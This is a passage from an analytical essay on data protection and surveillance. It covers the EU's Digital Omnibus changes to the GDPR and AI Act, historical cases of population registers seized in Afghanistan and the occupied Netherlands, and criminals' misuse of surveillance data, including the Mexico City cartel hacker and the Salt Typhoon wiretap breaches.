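The Commission published two proposals on 19 November 2025. One of them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus*, the Commission argued that companies should not have to comply before standards and guidance are ready. Legislators kept the surveillance bans and added a ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. But police software that searches recorded footage is on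 the high-risk list, so the delay postpones the Act's main protection against it by 16 months.

The other proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to it before it becomes law. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The table compares the main clauses, which Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describe.

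| Subject | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Depends on means reasonably likely to identify someone | Data is not personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person, even if another company can | Keeps the definition, adds an article on data with names replaced by codes |
| Developing and operating AI | Company must justify its legitimate interest case by case | New article recognises AI as a possible legitimate interest | Keeps the article in a shorter form |
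| Sensitive data in AI | Forbidden unless an existing exception applies | New exception | Keeps the exception, adds safeguards |
| Requests to see one's own data | Company may refuse if clearly unfounded or excessive | Company may also refuse if it considers the request an abuse | Company must show an "abusive intention" |
| Reporting data breaches to regulators | Within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Within 96 hours, and only if the risk is high | The same |
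| Cookies | Websites ask for consent | More exceptions, and browsers pass on users' choices | More exceptions, but no role for browsers |

The Parliament had still not adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus by 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), and talks with the Council can't begin until it does. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. In March, the EU's national leaders asked for agreement on such simplification measures before the end of 2026, but the Omnibus will almost certainly miss that date.

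### The AI clause

The Council reversed itself twice on the AI clause. A draft from February 2026 kept it. By April member states opposed it, although the EU's data protection authorities had been willing to accept it with safeguards, as Agence Europe (2026) reported. In May the Cypriot government, which then chaired the Council, moved the clause to a recital, which explains a law but is not binding. In June Germany and seven other states got a vote on the whole package postponed, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ireland took over the chair in July and put the clause back into the binding text on 3 September.

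The privacy group noyb, which Max Schrems founded in Austria, calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb's *AI* (2026) claims that any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful, including old chats and social media posts by people who have never used an AI company's products. It also notes that most American and Chinese AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. That gives Ireland a motive to support the text, though Germany and other large states also supported it.

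The word "automatically" is too strong, because a company would still have to show that it needs the data and that people's rights don't outweigh its interest, as the European Law Blog explains. Companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI in some cases. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, accepted this in principle in 2024, and in May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts.

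The clause would instead settle part of the test in advance. A company must currently define its interest precisely before it can be weighed against people's rights. If the law recognises developing and operating AI as an interest, a company could describe its purpose in those vague terms, which would make it much harder to weigh. The European Law Blog also raises the concern that recognising the interest at the start will influence the balancing that follows.

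"Operating" AI covers the questions people type, including what they reveal about others. The Council narrowed the new exception for sensitive data so that it does not cover data people supply while using a system, but it put no comparable limit in the general AI clause. Someone whom another person describes to a chatbot would still have a right to object, but would first have to find out that the company had their data.

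### Codes, requests and the promise to protect

The Commission says it is simplifying the rules without weakening protection, a claim that is most plausible for breach reports. Under the current rules, companies must tell the people affected only when a breach poses a high risk to them. Raising the threshold for telling regulators would therefore not leave those people less informed, though regulators would learn of fewer minor breaches.

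The definition of personal data matters beyond the GDPR because other EU laws rely on it, as EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, points out. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the list that matches codes to names, and sends the records to an AI company. The records are personal data for the hospital. Under the Commission's proposal, they would fall outside the GDPR for the AI company if it couldn't reasonably identify the patients. The EU's highest court has taken a similar view, so the proposal partly restates existing law. If the patients truly can't be identified from the records, the company poses little danger to them.

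But the company is the first to judge whether it can identify anyone, and it saves money if it decides that it can't. The deanonymisation experiments suggest that it could easily be wrong. The Council kept the old definition, which reduces the danger, but under its new article coded data may still be personal for one organisation and not for another.

The change to access requests would affect whether people can discover surveillance. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers data about themselves and information about some automated decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, published by netzpolitik.org, describes a study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to this and other past cases. They concluded that an employer could resist such a request by arguing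 that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The study was written for the European Trade Union Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but the reasoning is sound. The Council's version would protect the drivers better, because its example of abuse is someone who sends repeated requests solely to cause harm.

### What the Regulation costs

The Commission estimates that its package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, or about €11 for each person in the EU. It did not carry out an impact assessment. The larger argument for the package is that strict rules hold back European companies. The best evidence for this comes from the GDPR's introduction in 2018.

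Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in European and American technology firms before and after the Regulation took effect. In their early estimates, European firms had about 18 per cent fewer deals relative to American ones, and the average deal was about 40 per cent smaller. Their data covered only the first months, so the drop may partly reflect investors waiting to see how regulators would behave.

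*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The Regulation led about a third of the available apps to leave, and the arrival of new apps fell by half. The drop in new apps may matter more than the departures, because most apps have few users and nobody can tell in advance which new ones will succeed. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that the benefit to consumers would eventually fall by about a third. This estimate requires assumptions about apps that never existed, and it excludes the value of the privacy people gained.

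*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company. After the Regulation, European firms stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American firms and processed 15 per cent less. The economists calculated that firms behaved as though data had become 20 per cent more expensive.

Legislators wanted firms to keep less data, so part of that fall was intended. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, a law that stopped both sales would leave the three parties 8 better off in total, but a study of the company alone would record a loss of 6. The studies are strong evidence that the GDPR was expensive for businesses, but they cannot show whether it was too expensive because they did not measure the value of the privacy it protected.

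Strict privacy rules can also concentrate power over data in the largest companies, even while reducing how much data companies use. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after the Regulation took effect. They mostly dropped smaller suppliers, which increased the relative shares of Google and Facebook. The overall effect faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers.

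None of this work tested AI training, so it can't show how much the AI clause would save. Businesses say the present uncertainty is costly. A joint industry letter published by the Hungarian technology association IVSZ (2026) argues that long and unpredictable assessments discourage small firms from building AI in the EU. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) blames regulators for reading the GDPR too strictly and the Council for leaving them more room to do so.

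vzbv's *Digital Omnibus*, from the federation of German consumer organisations, replies that the amendments would make the law less certain because they add vague terms and exceptions for courts to interpret. The disagreement over the word "operation" in the AI clause supports this objection. EDRi's Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal adds, in an interview for Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent*, that the Commission never really showed that the problems come from the law rather than from poor enforcement.

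### A race or a correction

Legislators often correct burdensome rules, so a weaker rule doesn't prove that countries are in a race to loosen privacy protections. One test is to imagine that every other country had a law as strict as the GDPR. A correction would still be worth making because the old rule's burdens outweighed its benefits, whereas a change driven by a race would have no purpose, since no rival would have an advantage to match.

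Common templates, a single list of high-risk activities and a simpler way to report breaches would be useful in such a world. The AI clause is harder to classify. Clearer law has some value whatever other countries do, but if clarity were the only aim, legislators could have given it to everyone who relies on legitimate interest. The European Publishers Council complains in *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026) that the Council expressly recognised AI developers' interests while keeping strict limits on how newspapers use data about their own readers. Publishers want looser rules for themselves, but the unequal treatment is real, and the GDPR was meant to be neutral between technologies.

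The Commission's stated motive supports this reading. In answers to frequently asked questions, quoted by Jaeger (2026) in *The European Commission's Digital Package*, the Commission gave its aim as "to boost tech competitiveness and save money for EU businesses". The AI clause is therefore the one most likely to be a concession to competition. Member states first rejected it and then restored it.

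Yet it is an odd way to compete, because the GDPR protects people in the EU whichever country a company comes from. OpenAI and Google would therefore receive the same permission as a start-up in Prague, and noyb argues that they would gain more from it because they already hold more data and have more money to use it. Unlike the competitor in the earlier table, which lowered its protection to get ahead of a rival, the EU would lower its own people's protection and share the gain with its rivals' companies. The EU would gain an advantage only if looser rules persuaded developers to build in Europe or helped European firms more than foreign ones, and no study has shown either.

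American pressure may also have influenced the reform. The United States has repeatedly attacked European digital rules as unfair to its companies and threatened tariffs in response. If the EU gave way to these threats, the cause would be coercion by the US government, as in the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

### Countries that copied the Regulation

For most of the GDPR's existence, governments expanded privacy protections, contrary to the claim that competition erodes them. Brazil passed a law closely modelled on the GDPR in 2018. Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar, counted 162 countries with data privacy laws by early 2023, many of them with European features.

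European law rewarded countries for protecting personal data. Companies can send personal data freely from the EU to a country if the Commission finds its protection "adequate", while transfers elsewhere need extra legal safeguards. Japan and South Korea both received this status after strengthening their protections. Britain loosened its version of the GDPR in 2025 but stayed close enough for the Commission to renew its status. Access to European data works like the premium in the earlier example of two companies.

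A law modeled on the GDPR may still do little to limit state surveillance. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 borrows several of the GDPR's principles, including the need for a legal basis, but it leaves the police broad powers to collect data. Chinese police have continued connecting language models to their platforms since it took effect. The spread of European rules is therefore better evidence against a race among governments to weaken the rules for companies than against a race to expand state surveillance.

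Whether a country has an adequacy decision also depends on the EU's own standard. If the Digital Omnibus lowers that standard, a country will be able to lower its own protection too and still keep its adequacy decision.

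## Population registers taken over by an enemy: Afghanistan and the Netherlands

The European rule against using data for a new, incompatible purpose works only while somebody enforces it. An army that captures a capital also captures the government's files, and it has no reason to keep the promises under which people gave their details. The Taliban's victory in Afghanistan in 2021 and the German occupation of the Netherlands in 1940 are two of the clearest tests of the claim about data falling into hostile hands.

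### What the Afghan databases held

After 2001, foreign governments paid for several databases that identified Afghans by their fingerprints, irises and faces. Software matched each new scan against the stored ones, which is the only part of this case that involves anything like AI. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published in March 2022, examined six systems. The four largest had different purposes.

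| System | Why officials wanted it | What it held besides biometrics |
|---|---|---|
| American military database (ABIS), fed by portable scanners | To identify insurgents and vet people who worked on American bases or projects | For some people, the American agency they worked for |
| Afghan police database (AABIS) | To keep criminals and Taliban members out of the army and police | Links to prison and police records |
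| Army and police payroll (APPS) | To pay the security forces | Home address, relatives, ethnicity, religion, and two people who had vouched for the employee |
| Electronic identity card (e-Tazkira) | To prove identity | Religion, ethnicity, tribal links, profession, education |

The American database held records on at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, and military guidance called for enrolling everyone who lived in an operational area. AABIS may have held as many as 8.1 million records, according to FindBiometrics. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases* estimates that the payroll held about half a million records. A security official from the fallen government gave an estimate of more than 700,000 in PBS's *U.S.-built databases, biometric data a potential tool of the Taliban*.

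These purposes were reasonable, because Afghan commanders had been drawing pay for "ghost soldiers" who existed only on paper, and fingerprints make it harder to invent a soldier or enrol the same man twice. But paying soldiers did not require recording a recruit's religion or the family ties of the people who vouched for him. An earlier police payroll, which the United Nations Development Programme created in 2007, held names, ranks and bank details but no biometrics.

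Some Afghans saw the danger years in advance. A former deputy commander in the armed forces told Human Rights Watch that he had registered for his identity card as a farmer. Five of the six judges it interviewed had also concealed their profession. The judges couldn't do the same in the Supreme Court's payroll system, because their employer knew who they were. That system held their fingerprints, addresses and number plates.

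### What the Taliban captured

Accounts conflict about what the Taliban obtained in August 2021. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the Taliban had AABIS. One former official told a journalist that they had the APPS payroll, but a former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff had lost access to it a week before Kabul fell. The adviser had spoken to technology officers and a senior employee of the company that managed the system, who believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country.

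Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of British Defence Intelligence, reached a different conclusion in *The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025). He wrote that all the biometric details held by the old government were believed to have passed to the Taliban. His description of the payroll relied on an August 2021 article published before the adviser gave his account, so the capture of the payroll database is less certain than his review suggests.

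It is less doubtful that the Taliban obtained ordinary paperwork. Afghan units burned documents and tried to destroy computers, but Rimmer reports that the Taliban still received service, pension, bank and hospital records for soldiers and police. At the intelligence service, they also obtained information on possible informers.

The Taliban also reportedly captured some of the portable scanners. Sources cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation thought these would be of limited use because the data was stored elsewhere, but two American servicemen told Human Rights Watch that each device could hold at least several thousand profiles. In 2022 researchers from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought used American military scanners on eBay and found the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people stored on one of them.

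### How the Taliban used the records

In November 2021 Taliban fighters detained a former military commander for 12 days, took his fingerprints and scanned his irises. He recognised the American scanner from his own training. They told him they would kill him if the scanner confirmed he had been in the military, but it found no match and they let him go. His account to Human Rights Watch is good evidence that the Taliban were trying to use biometrics, and that their data had gaps.

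The judges' evidence is more indirect. One judge, known for her work against domestic violence, said that when Taliban members didn't find her at home, they went to her mother's house. She believed that only the Supreme Court's system held that address. Members of a Telegram group for judges reported that officials at a passport office in Bamiyan had used fingerprints to identify and arrest a judge. A Taliban brigade commander told a news outlet that his unit was using American scanners to search government databases, but he may have been boasting to frighten people. In 2016 and 2017, Taliban fighters had used fingerprint scanners to pick out members of the security forces on buses, and killed them. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* points out that nobody knows where they got that data.

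The harm from simpler records is better documented. Human Rights Watch found that between August and October 2021 the Taliban used employment files to identify former members of the security forces for arrest and execution. It documented 47 killings or enforced disappearances in that period, although it did not trace all of them to files. At checkpoints, fighters checked people against printed lists of names and photographs.

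Many of these people would have been in danger anyway, because their neighbours knew what they had done. Thompson, in *A cautionary tale on mass data collection, from Afghanistan*, reports a Human Rights Watch researcher's view that the Taliban had other ways to find people but that the databases made hiding harder. This is probably the main effect of biometrics, since a soldier who moves to a city where nobody knows him can still be identified by his fingerprints.

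### A British list sent by mistake

Britain created another dangerous list through its Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy, which offered to resettle interpreters and others whose work for the British had put them at risk. In February 2022 an official at the Ministry of Defence sent a spreadsheet of applicants to a trusted contact outside government to help check who was eligible. It appeared to cover about 150 people, but it also contained hidden data that the sender did not know about, and LBC puts the real number at 18,714.

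The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when an anonymous user posted the details of ten people on Facebook. That September it obtained a superinjunction, a court order that bans people from reporting even that the order exists. It lasted until 15 July 2025. Ministers meanwhile set up a secret relocation scheme. By May 2025 Britain had moved 16,156 people affected by the leak, under this and other schemes.

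Those who remained in Afghanistan had no official warning, so they couldn't decide for themselves whether to move house or change their phone number. But an announcement would have revealed the list's existence to the Taliban. Rimmer thought that the secrecy and the special scheme might have made the list look more valuable than it was. The House of Commons Defence Committee later accepted that a short period of secrecy may have been justified but criticised how long it lasted, according to *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), a summary by the advocacy group AfghanEvac.

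The committee also called the leak "a foreseeable systemic failure" (quoted in UK Defence Journal, *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*). The ministry had been using improvised spreadsheets to manage cases in which lives were at stake. The Public Accounts Committee said the unit that handled applications had recorded 49 separate data breaches by August 2025. Rahmati (2026) reported another a year later in *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time*.

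### The official review and the families' reports

The government asked Rimmer to reassess the danger, and his review led to the end of both the secret scheme and the superinjunction. He interviewed officials, aid workers, academics and resettled Afghans, mostly in February and March 2025. He concluded that killings continued but found little evidence of a systematic campaign of revenge. He judged that the Taliban were now more interested in people who threatened their rule, and that they already had plenty of data if they did want revenge, so the list was "highly unlikely" to be what made them act against someone.

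Researchers from Refugee Legal Support, a charity, and two British universities surveyed 350 Afghans, 231 of whom had learned from the ministry that their data was in the leak. According to Lancaster University's *Ministry of Defence Afghan data leak*, 200 of the 231 (87 per cent) reported risks or threats to themselves or their families. Arab News' *Dozens of Afghans say colleagues, relatives killed after UK data breach* reports that 49 said relatives or colleagues had been killed because of the leak.

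The survey shows that many affected people believed the leak had led to deaths, but it can't establish that the leak caused them. A relative may know who carried out a killing without knowing how the killers chose their victim. Each of the 49 respondents reported at least one death, so the number of deaths could be higher than 49, or lower if several respondents described the same one. People who had suffered most may also have been more willing to answer. Still, the survey recorded many threats against individual families, which aid agencies and officials could easily miss.

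Rimmer's method had different weaknesses. Some of the people he interviewed didn't know about the leak, and the superinjunction prevented him from telling them. One source, who helps Afghans with their applications, described deliberate killings and a Taliban unit that hunted Afghans who had worked with British special forces. Rimmer told MPs in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that he had sought corroboration and found none. The committee later heard from more people who described continuing or increasing attacks. It found his review coherent and fair but declined to treat it as conclusive about the risk.

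Rimmer's argument that the Taliban already had the data is also stronger for a former policeman whose pension file they inherited than for a driver or mechanic whom the British had employed directly, who might appear in no Afghan government file. Rimmer told MPs that the Taliban knew a lot about such people too, but that his task did not include breaking the list down by group. He also argued that local people generally knew who had worked for foreigners. That would make the list less useful in a person's home village, but it wouldn't protect somebody who had moved away to hide.

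The review and the survey contradict each other less than they appear to. Suppose 10,000 people on the list are still in Afghanistan, and the leak adds 0.1 percentage points to each person's chance of being killed in a year. The leak would then be very unlikely to cause any particular person's death, but would cause about ten deaths a year. Rawadari, an Afghan human rights group whose figures Rimmer cites, documented 91 extrajudicial killings of former government employees and their relatives in 2024 and found it extremely difficult to determine the reasons for them. Ten additional deaths could go unnoticed in a total like that.

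A better test would compare people on the list with similar people who applied after the official sent it. If those on the list were arrested or killed more often, the leak would be the most likely reason. Neither the review nor the survey made that comparison, and no public proof shows that the Taliban obtained the full list.

### The Dutch register

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since the mid-nineteenth century, and in the 1930s they adopted a uniform system with a card for every resident. The card was transferred when the resident moved to another town, and it recorded their religion. Recording religion was unremarkable in a country where Catholics, Protestants and others had their own schools, newspapers and political parties. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant who ran the national inspectorate of the registers, was proud of how complete they were.

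Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May 1940, and the Dutch army surrendered within five days. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to their municipality. About 160,000 people did so, of whom the Germans classed some 140,000 as Jews. Few people refused, since refusal carried a prison sentence and anyone whose population register card already said "Israelite" was unlikely to go unnoticed. Officials in Amsterdam used the information to draw a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews.

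Lentz also designed an exceptionally hard-to-forge identity card with a photograph and a fingerprint. Jews' cards carried a large J. When the deportations began in July 1942, the authorities could send summonses to people's home addresses, and anyone who went into hiding needed a false card. A good forgery might satisfy a policeman on the street, but it would fail if he checked it against the register.

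On the night of 27 March 1943, a resistance group that included the artists Willem Arondéus and Gerrit van der Veen attacked the Amsterdam registry to prevent such checks. Dressed as policemen, they drugged the guards, emptied the drawers onto the floor and set off explosives. Sympathetic firefighters responded slowly and then soaked many of the surviving cards. By the usual estimate, the attack destroyed only about 15 per cent of the records. The Germans executed twelve of those involved.

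By then the Germans had deported about half of the roughly 107,000 Jews they would take from the country. They also had the separate lists drawn up in 1941, so burning the original cards could not undo the registration. An office in The Hague kept duplicate records of the identity cards, so officials could check suspected forgeries without the Amsterdam files. British aircraft bombed that office in April 1944 at the request of the resistance, killing about 60 people, most of them staff. The raid helped people still in hiding, but it came after nearly all the deportations.

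### How much the register explains

In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), William Seltzer and Margo Anderson compare the wartime use of population data and give death rates for Jews in three occupied countries. They consider the Dutch registration system an important reason the rates differed.

| Country | Share of Jews who died | Population register before the war | Main authority under occupation |
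|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 73% | Yes, with religion | German civilian government |
| Belgium | 40% | Yes, without religion | German military government |
| France | 25% | None | German military government and the French Vichy regime |

The order of the Jewish death rates in the Netherlands, Belgium and France matches the amount of data each state held in advance, but three countries are too few to separate the effect of the register from that of their other differences. The Germans also ordered Jews to register in Belgium and occupied France in 1940, and the Paris police used the resulting card index to make mass arrests. All three countries therefore had Jewish registers, but the Dutch also had an older record that officials could use to check who was missing.

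Other historians give more weight to how the Germans organised the deportations. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller argue that the German police in the Netherlands had unusual freedom to run them and kept the trains going with few interruptions until most Jews had been deported. In France the Germans relied more on the Vichy government, whose cooperation declined after public protests in 1942. Griffioen and Zeller also point out that large networks for hiding people developed too late in the Netherlands. Many Jews in Belgium were recent immigrants who had reason to distrust officials, and more of them went into hiding early.

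Marnix Croes found that survival rates varied greatly between Dutch municipalities, although all of them had the same type of register. He attributes some of the variation to how hard the German security police hunted for people in hiding. A complete register therefore did not by itself determine who survived, but it may still have raised the death rate in every municipality.

The register probably mattered most at the beginning. It discouraged people from evading registration and gave the authorities the addresses they needed to send summonses. Once people had left their homes, their survival depended more on whether somebody would hide them and whether somebody else betrayed them. The most we can conclude is that the register made the deportations faster and more complete. No study has shown how much of the 33-percentage-point gap between the Dutch and Belgian death rates it accounts for.

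### Fewer fields and faster destruction

Data minimisation means collecting only what a task requires and deleting it when the task is finished. In the Netherlands, most of the harm came from recording religion on the card. Without that field, the Germans would still have had everyone's address, but they would have depended much more on Jews reporting themselves. In Afghanistan, the payroll's managers recorded people from the day they enlisted and did not delete the records, so those who had left the army years earlier were still exposed.

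Removing "ethnicity" from the Afghan identity card database would have protected people only partly. Privacy International notes that an Afghan's mother tongue and the names of his father and grandfather can easily reveal his ethnicity.

The design of a biometric system can also limit the harm. A fingerprint stored only on an identity card lets an official check that the card belongs to the person holding it. A database of everyone's fingerprints also lets him identify an unknown person by their print, as the Taliban tried to do with the commander. Pay offices could use the first method for routine checks, but they would still need some kind of shared database to catch a man who enrolled twice, so preventing fraud makes the people enrolled less safe.

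Storing records in separate places protects people less than it seems to. Regional offices in Afghanistan could open identity records only for their own region, but authorised staff in Kabul could open all of them, and whoever held Kabul could command those staff. Each Dutch municipality kept its own cards, but the occupiers could build a national list because the cards had a standard format and officials in nearly every town followed orders. Splitting up files gains time and gives more people a chance to refuse orders, but that chance helps only if some of them do refuse.

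Destroying a register works only before the enemy has copied it. The Amsterdam attackers were two years too late, whereas the Americans may have removed the Afghan payroll servers with a week to spare. Governments have a reason to wait, because a ministry that wipes its payroll early can't pay the soldiers who are still fighting. One answer is to encrypt the records and keep the only key in another country, where someone can delete it in minutes and leave the captured copies unreadable. If local staff also had a key or password, an invader could force them to reveal it. The Taliban ordered one Afghan court administrator to hand over his password to the criminal case files.

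The Defence Committee wants the British government to set enforceable minimum standards for any dataset whose exposure could plausibly put lives at risk. Such standards would have covered the relocation spreadsheet, and stricter limits on what officials store would also leave less for criminals to steal. But the Dutch would probably not have counted their religion column as such a risk in 1936, because it seemed dangerous only after the government changed.

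## Surveillance data in the hands of criminals: Mexico City and after

Criminals can exploit a government's surveillance data while that government is still in power, though warnings about such data falling into hostile hands usually concern a future ruler. In 2018 a hacker working for the Sinaloa cartel used Mexico City's street cameras to follow an FBI official and identify the people the official was meeting.

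### Following an FBI official

The story became public in June 2025, when the Justice Department's inspector general released a partly redacted report, *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case against former cartel boss Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, a person connected to the cartel told an agent that the cartel had hired a hacker who offered a menu of services for exploiting phones and other devices.

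The hacker watched people going in and out of the American embassy and picked out those who might interest the cartel, including the FBI's assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the attaché's mobile number to obtain the phone's location and a list of calls made and received, then followed the attaché through the city's cameras and identified the people the attaché met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used this information to intimidate potential sources and cooperating witnesses, and killed some of them.

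The phone data and the cameras were much more dangerous together than apart. The phone's location could show that the attaché was in a certain café, but not who else was at the table. With that location, the hacker could work out which of the city's many cameras to check to see the companion.

The evidence for this account is thin in places. The claim that the hacker existed comes from the cartel contact, and the claim that the killings happened comes from the case agent. The inspector general doesn't say how many people died. Lyngaas dates the events to "2018 or earlier" in *Mexican drug cartel used hacker to track FBI official*. Cartels killed suspected informants long before cities had cameras, so the cartel might have discovered some of the victims anyway.

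It is also unclear how the hacker got the data. One passage of the audit describes the hacker using the phone number to obtain the records, while another refers to "compromising" the phone. Reuters later changed "hacked phones" to "used phone data" in the headline of *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025). The difference matters because a more secure phone would not have helped if the records came from the phone company or a bribed employee. The hacker may likewise have broken into the camera system or paid someone who already had access.

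Nothing in the audit suggests that the hacker used AI. One skilled person followed one official, and a rich enough criminal could always arrange that kind of targeted work. But in a 2022 memorandum, the inspector general had already listed facial recognition and data mining among the advances that made it easier for criminals to identify FBI staff.

### What the inspector general recommended

The FBI calls the wider danger "ubiquitous technical surveillance", meaning the widespread collection and analysis of data that connects people to things, events or places. The data comes from cameras, phones, payments, travel records and online activity. Some officials at the FBI and the CIA described the threat as "existential". Exploiting the data can take little skill. In another of the audit's examples, the head of a crime family suspected an employee of informing, so he searched the employee's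 call log for numbers that might belong to law enforcement.

The inspector general found the FBI's response inadequate. A group of senior officials had produced one page of general weaknesses, although the counterintelligence division had already completed a detailed study of how such data could expose a typical investigation. The FBI later said that the page was only an outline.

The inspector general recommended that the FBI include every known weakness in its plan, finish a strategy and name officials with the authority to carry it out, decide who takes charge after an incident, and expand its advanced training. The FBI neither agreed nor disagreed but promised corrective action.

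Because they come from an audit of the FBI, these recommendations cover only what the FBI does. They don't change the cameras or phone records. An agent can learn to leave a phone at home before meeting an informant, but most people can't live that way. The FBI also benefits from the same data. The 2022 memorandum urged it to use the technology for investigations as well as defend against it, so the agency has reason to want better protection for its staff without wanting less data about everyone else.

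### A notebook in Minnesota

Criminals can buy some of this information legally. On 14 June 2025 Vance Boelter killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota legislator and former speaker of the state's House, and her husband Mark at their home. He also shot and wounded State Senator John Hoffman and his wife Yvette. Police found a list of 11 data brokers in Boelter's car, with notes on which were free and how much information each needed for a search, according to The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker’s alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025). His notebooks named more than 45 state and federal officials, and 404 Media reported that Hortman's home address was beside her name.

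The sites on the list are people-search services, which combine addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names and offer them free or for a small fee. A related trade sells location data to government agencies. The Minnesota Star Tribune found it unclear whether Boelter had used the sites, and Newstalk ZB notes that Hoffman had published his own address on his legislative website. The list is good evidence that an attacker thought brokers would be useful, but it does little to show that the victims would have been safe without them.

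Boelter pleaded guilty to federal charges in June 2026 in return for prosecutors not seeking the death penalty, and received two life sentences plus 40 years, KSL's *Man who killed top Minnesota lawmaker and her husband* reports. In September he still faced state charges, including two counts of murder and four of attempted murder, according to CBS News' *Vance Boelter to make second state appearance after revealing defense strategy*.

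### Cameras without a password

Other data is left unprotected online. Flock Safety sells cameras to American police forces, schools and other organisations. Many of its cameras read number plates, but its Condor model films people and can automatically zoom in on their faces. Benn Jordan, a YouTuber, and Jon Gaines, a security researcher, found at least 60 Condors streaming to the internet without a password, as 404 Media reported in *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves*. Anyone could watch the live feed, download 30 days of video and change the settings. A reporter checked this by standing in front of two of the cameras in Bakersfield, California, and watching himself on his phone.

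The Condor cameras did some of the tracking automatically. One zoomed in on a man rollerblading along a path in Georgia and followed him as he passed, and another exposed camera showed him minutes later. Jordan also identified particular people from the footage using publicly available tools. A stalker could have done the same at playgrounds and car parks without the skills of the hacker in Mexico City.

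Flock told WPTV that only a small number of cameras were affected and called the exposure "an isolated configuration issue". WPTV also reported that outsiders could delete video, so a criminal could have destroyed evidence as well as watched people. In WBUR's *Inside the AI surveillance state*, Jordan later put the number of exposed cameras at nearly 70 and said some were still open. There is no public evidence that anyone used them to commit a crime, but such a crime would be hard to trace because viewers needed no account.

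### Intruders in the wiretap systems

Some of the most sensitive surveillance records show whom the authorities are watching. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state, got into at least nine American telecommunications companies and dozens of others worldwide, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). At several American companies, it reached the "lawful intercept" systems that hold wiretap requests. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied information subject to court-ordered requests. The Record reported that they intercepted calls and text messages in some cases. A foreign intelligence service with a list of wiretaps could use it to check whether the United States had discovered its spies.

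American law requires telephone companies to make their networks accessible for court-ordered wiretaps. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, argues that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that companies had built to comply. This overstates the system's role. In Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official described the wiretap systems as just one of several targets. The hackers would probably have attacked the companies for their call records anyway, but the law meant that the companies also had wiretap systems to exploit.

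The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the wiretap law also required telephone companies to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November. After the hack, the FBI, which has long complained that encryption obstructs investigations, advised Americans to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

Hackers reached the FBI's systems in 2026. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, linked the first incident to a system for managing wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants. The FBI had noticed unusual activity on 17 February. According to Thomas (2026), in *FBI Warns Congress*, the system held personal data about the subjects of investigations and records of whom people under surveillance had called. The FBI found that the intruders had come in through an outside vendor, and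 it classified the breach as a "major incident". Several news organisations named China as the suspect.

In September the criminal group ShinyHunters announced that it had broken into the FBI's jobs portal and taken data on nearly all the bureau's employees. The group was known to exaggerate, but the New York Times examined some of the records and found home addresses, work assignments and details of relatives, according to *NYT*, The Insider's Russian-language summary of the newspaper's reporting. The stolen data also included psychiatric and medical assessments. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* that the files showed which analysts worked on China, Russia or electronic surveillance. A buyer of this data could look up who mattered, which the cartel's hacker in Mexico City had to work out by watching an embassy entrance.

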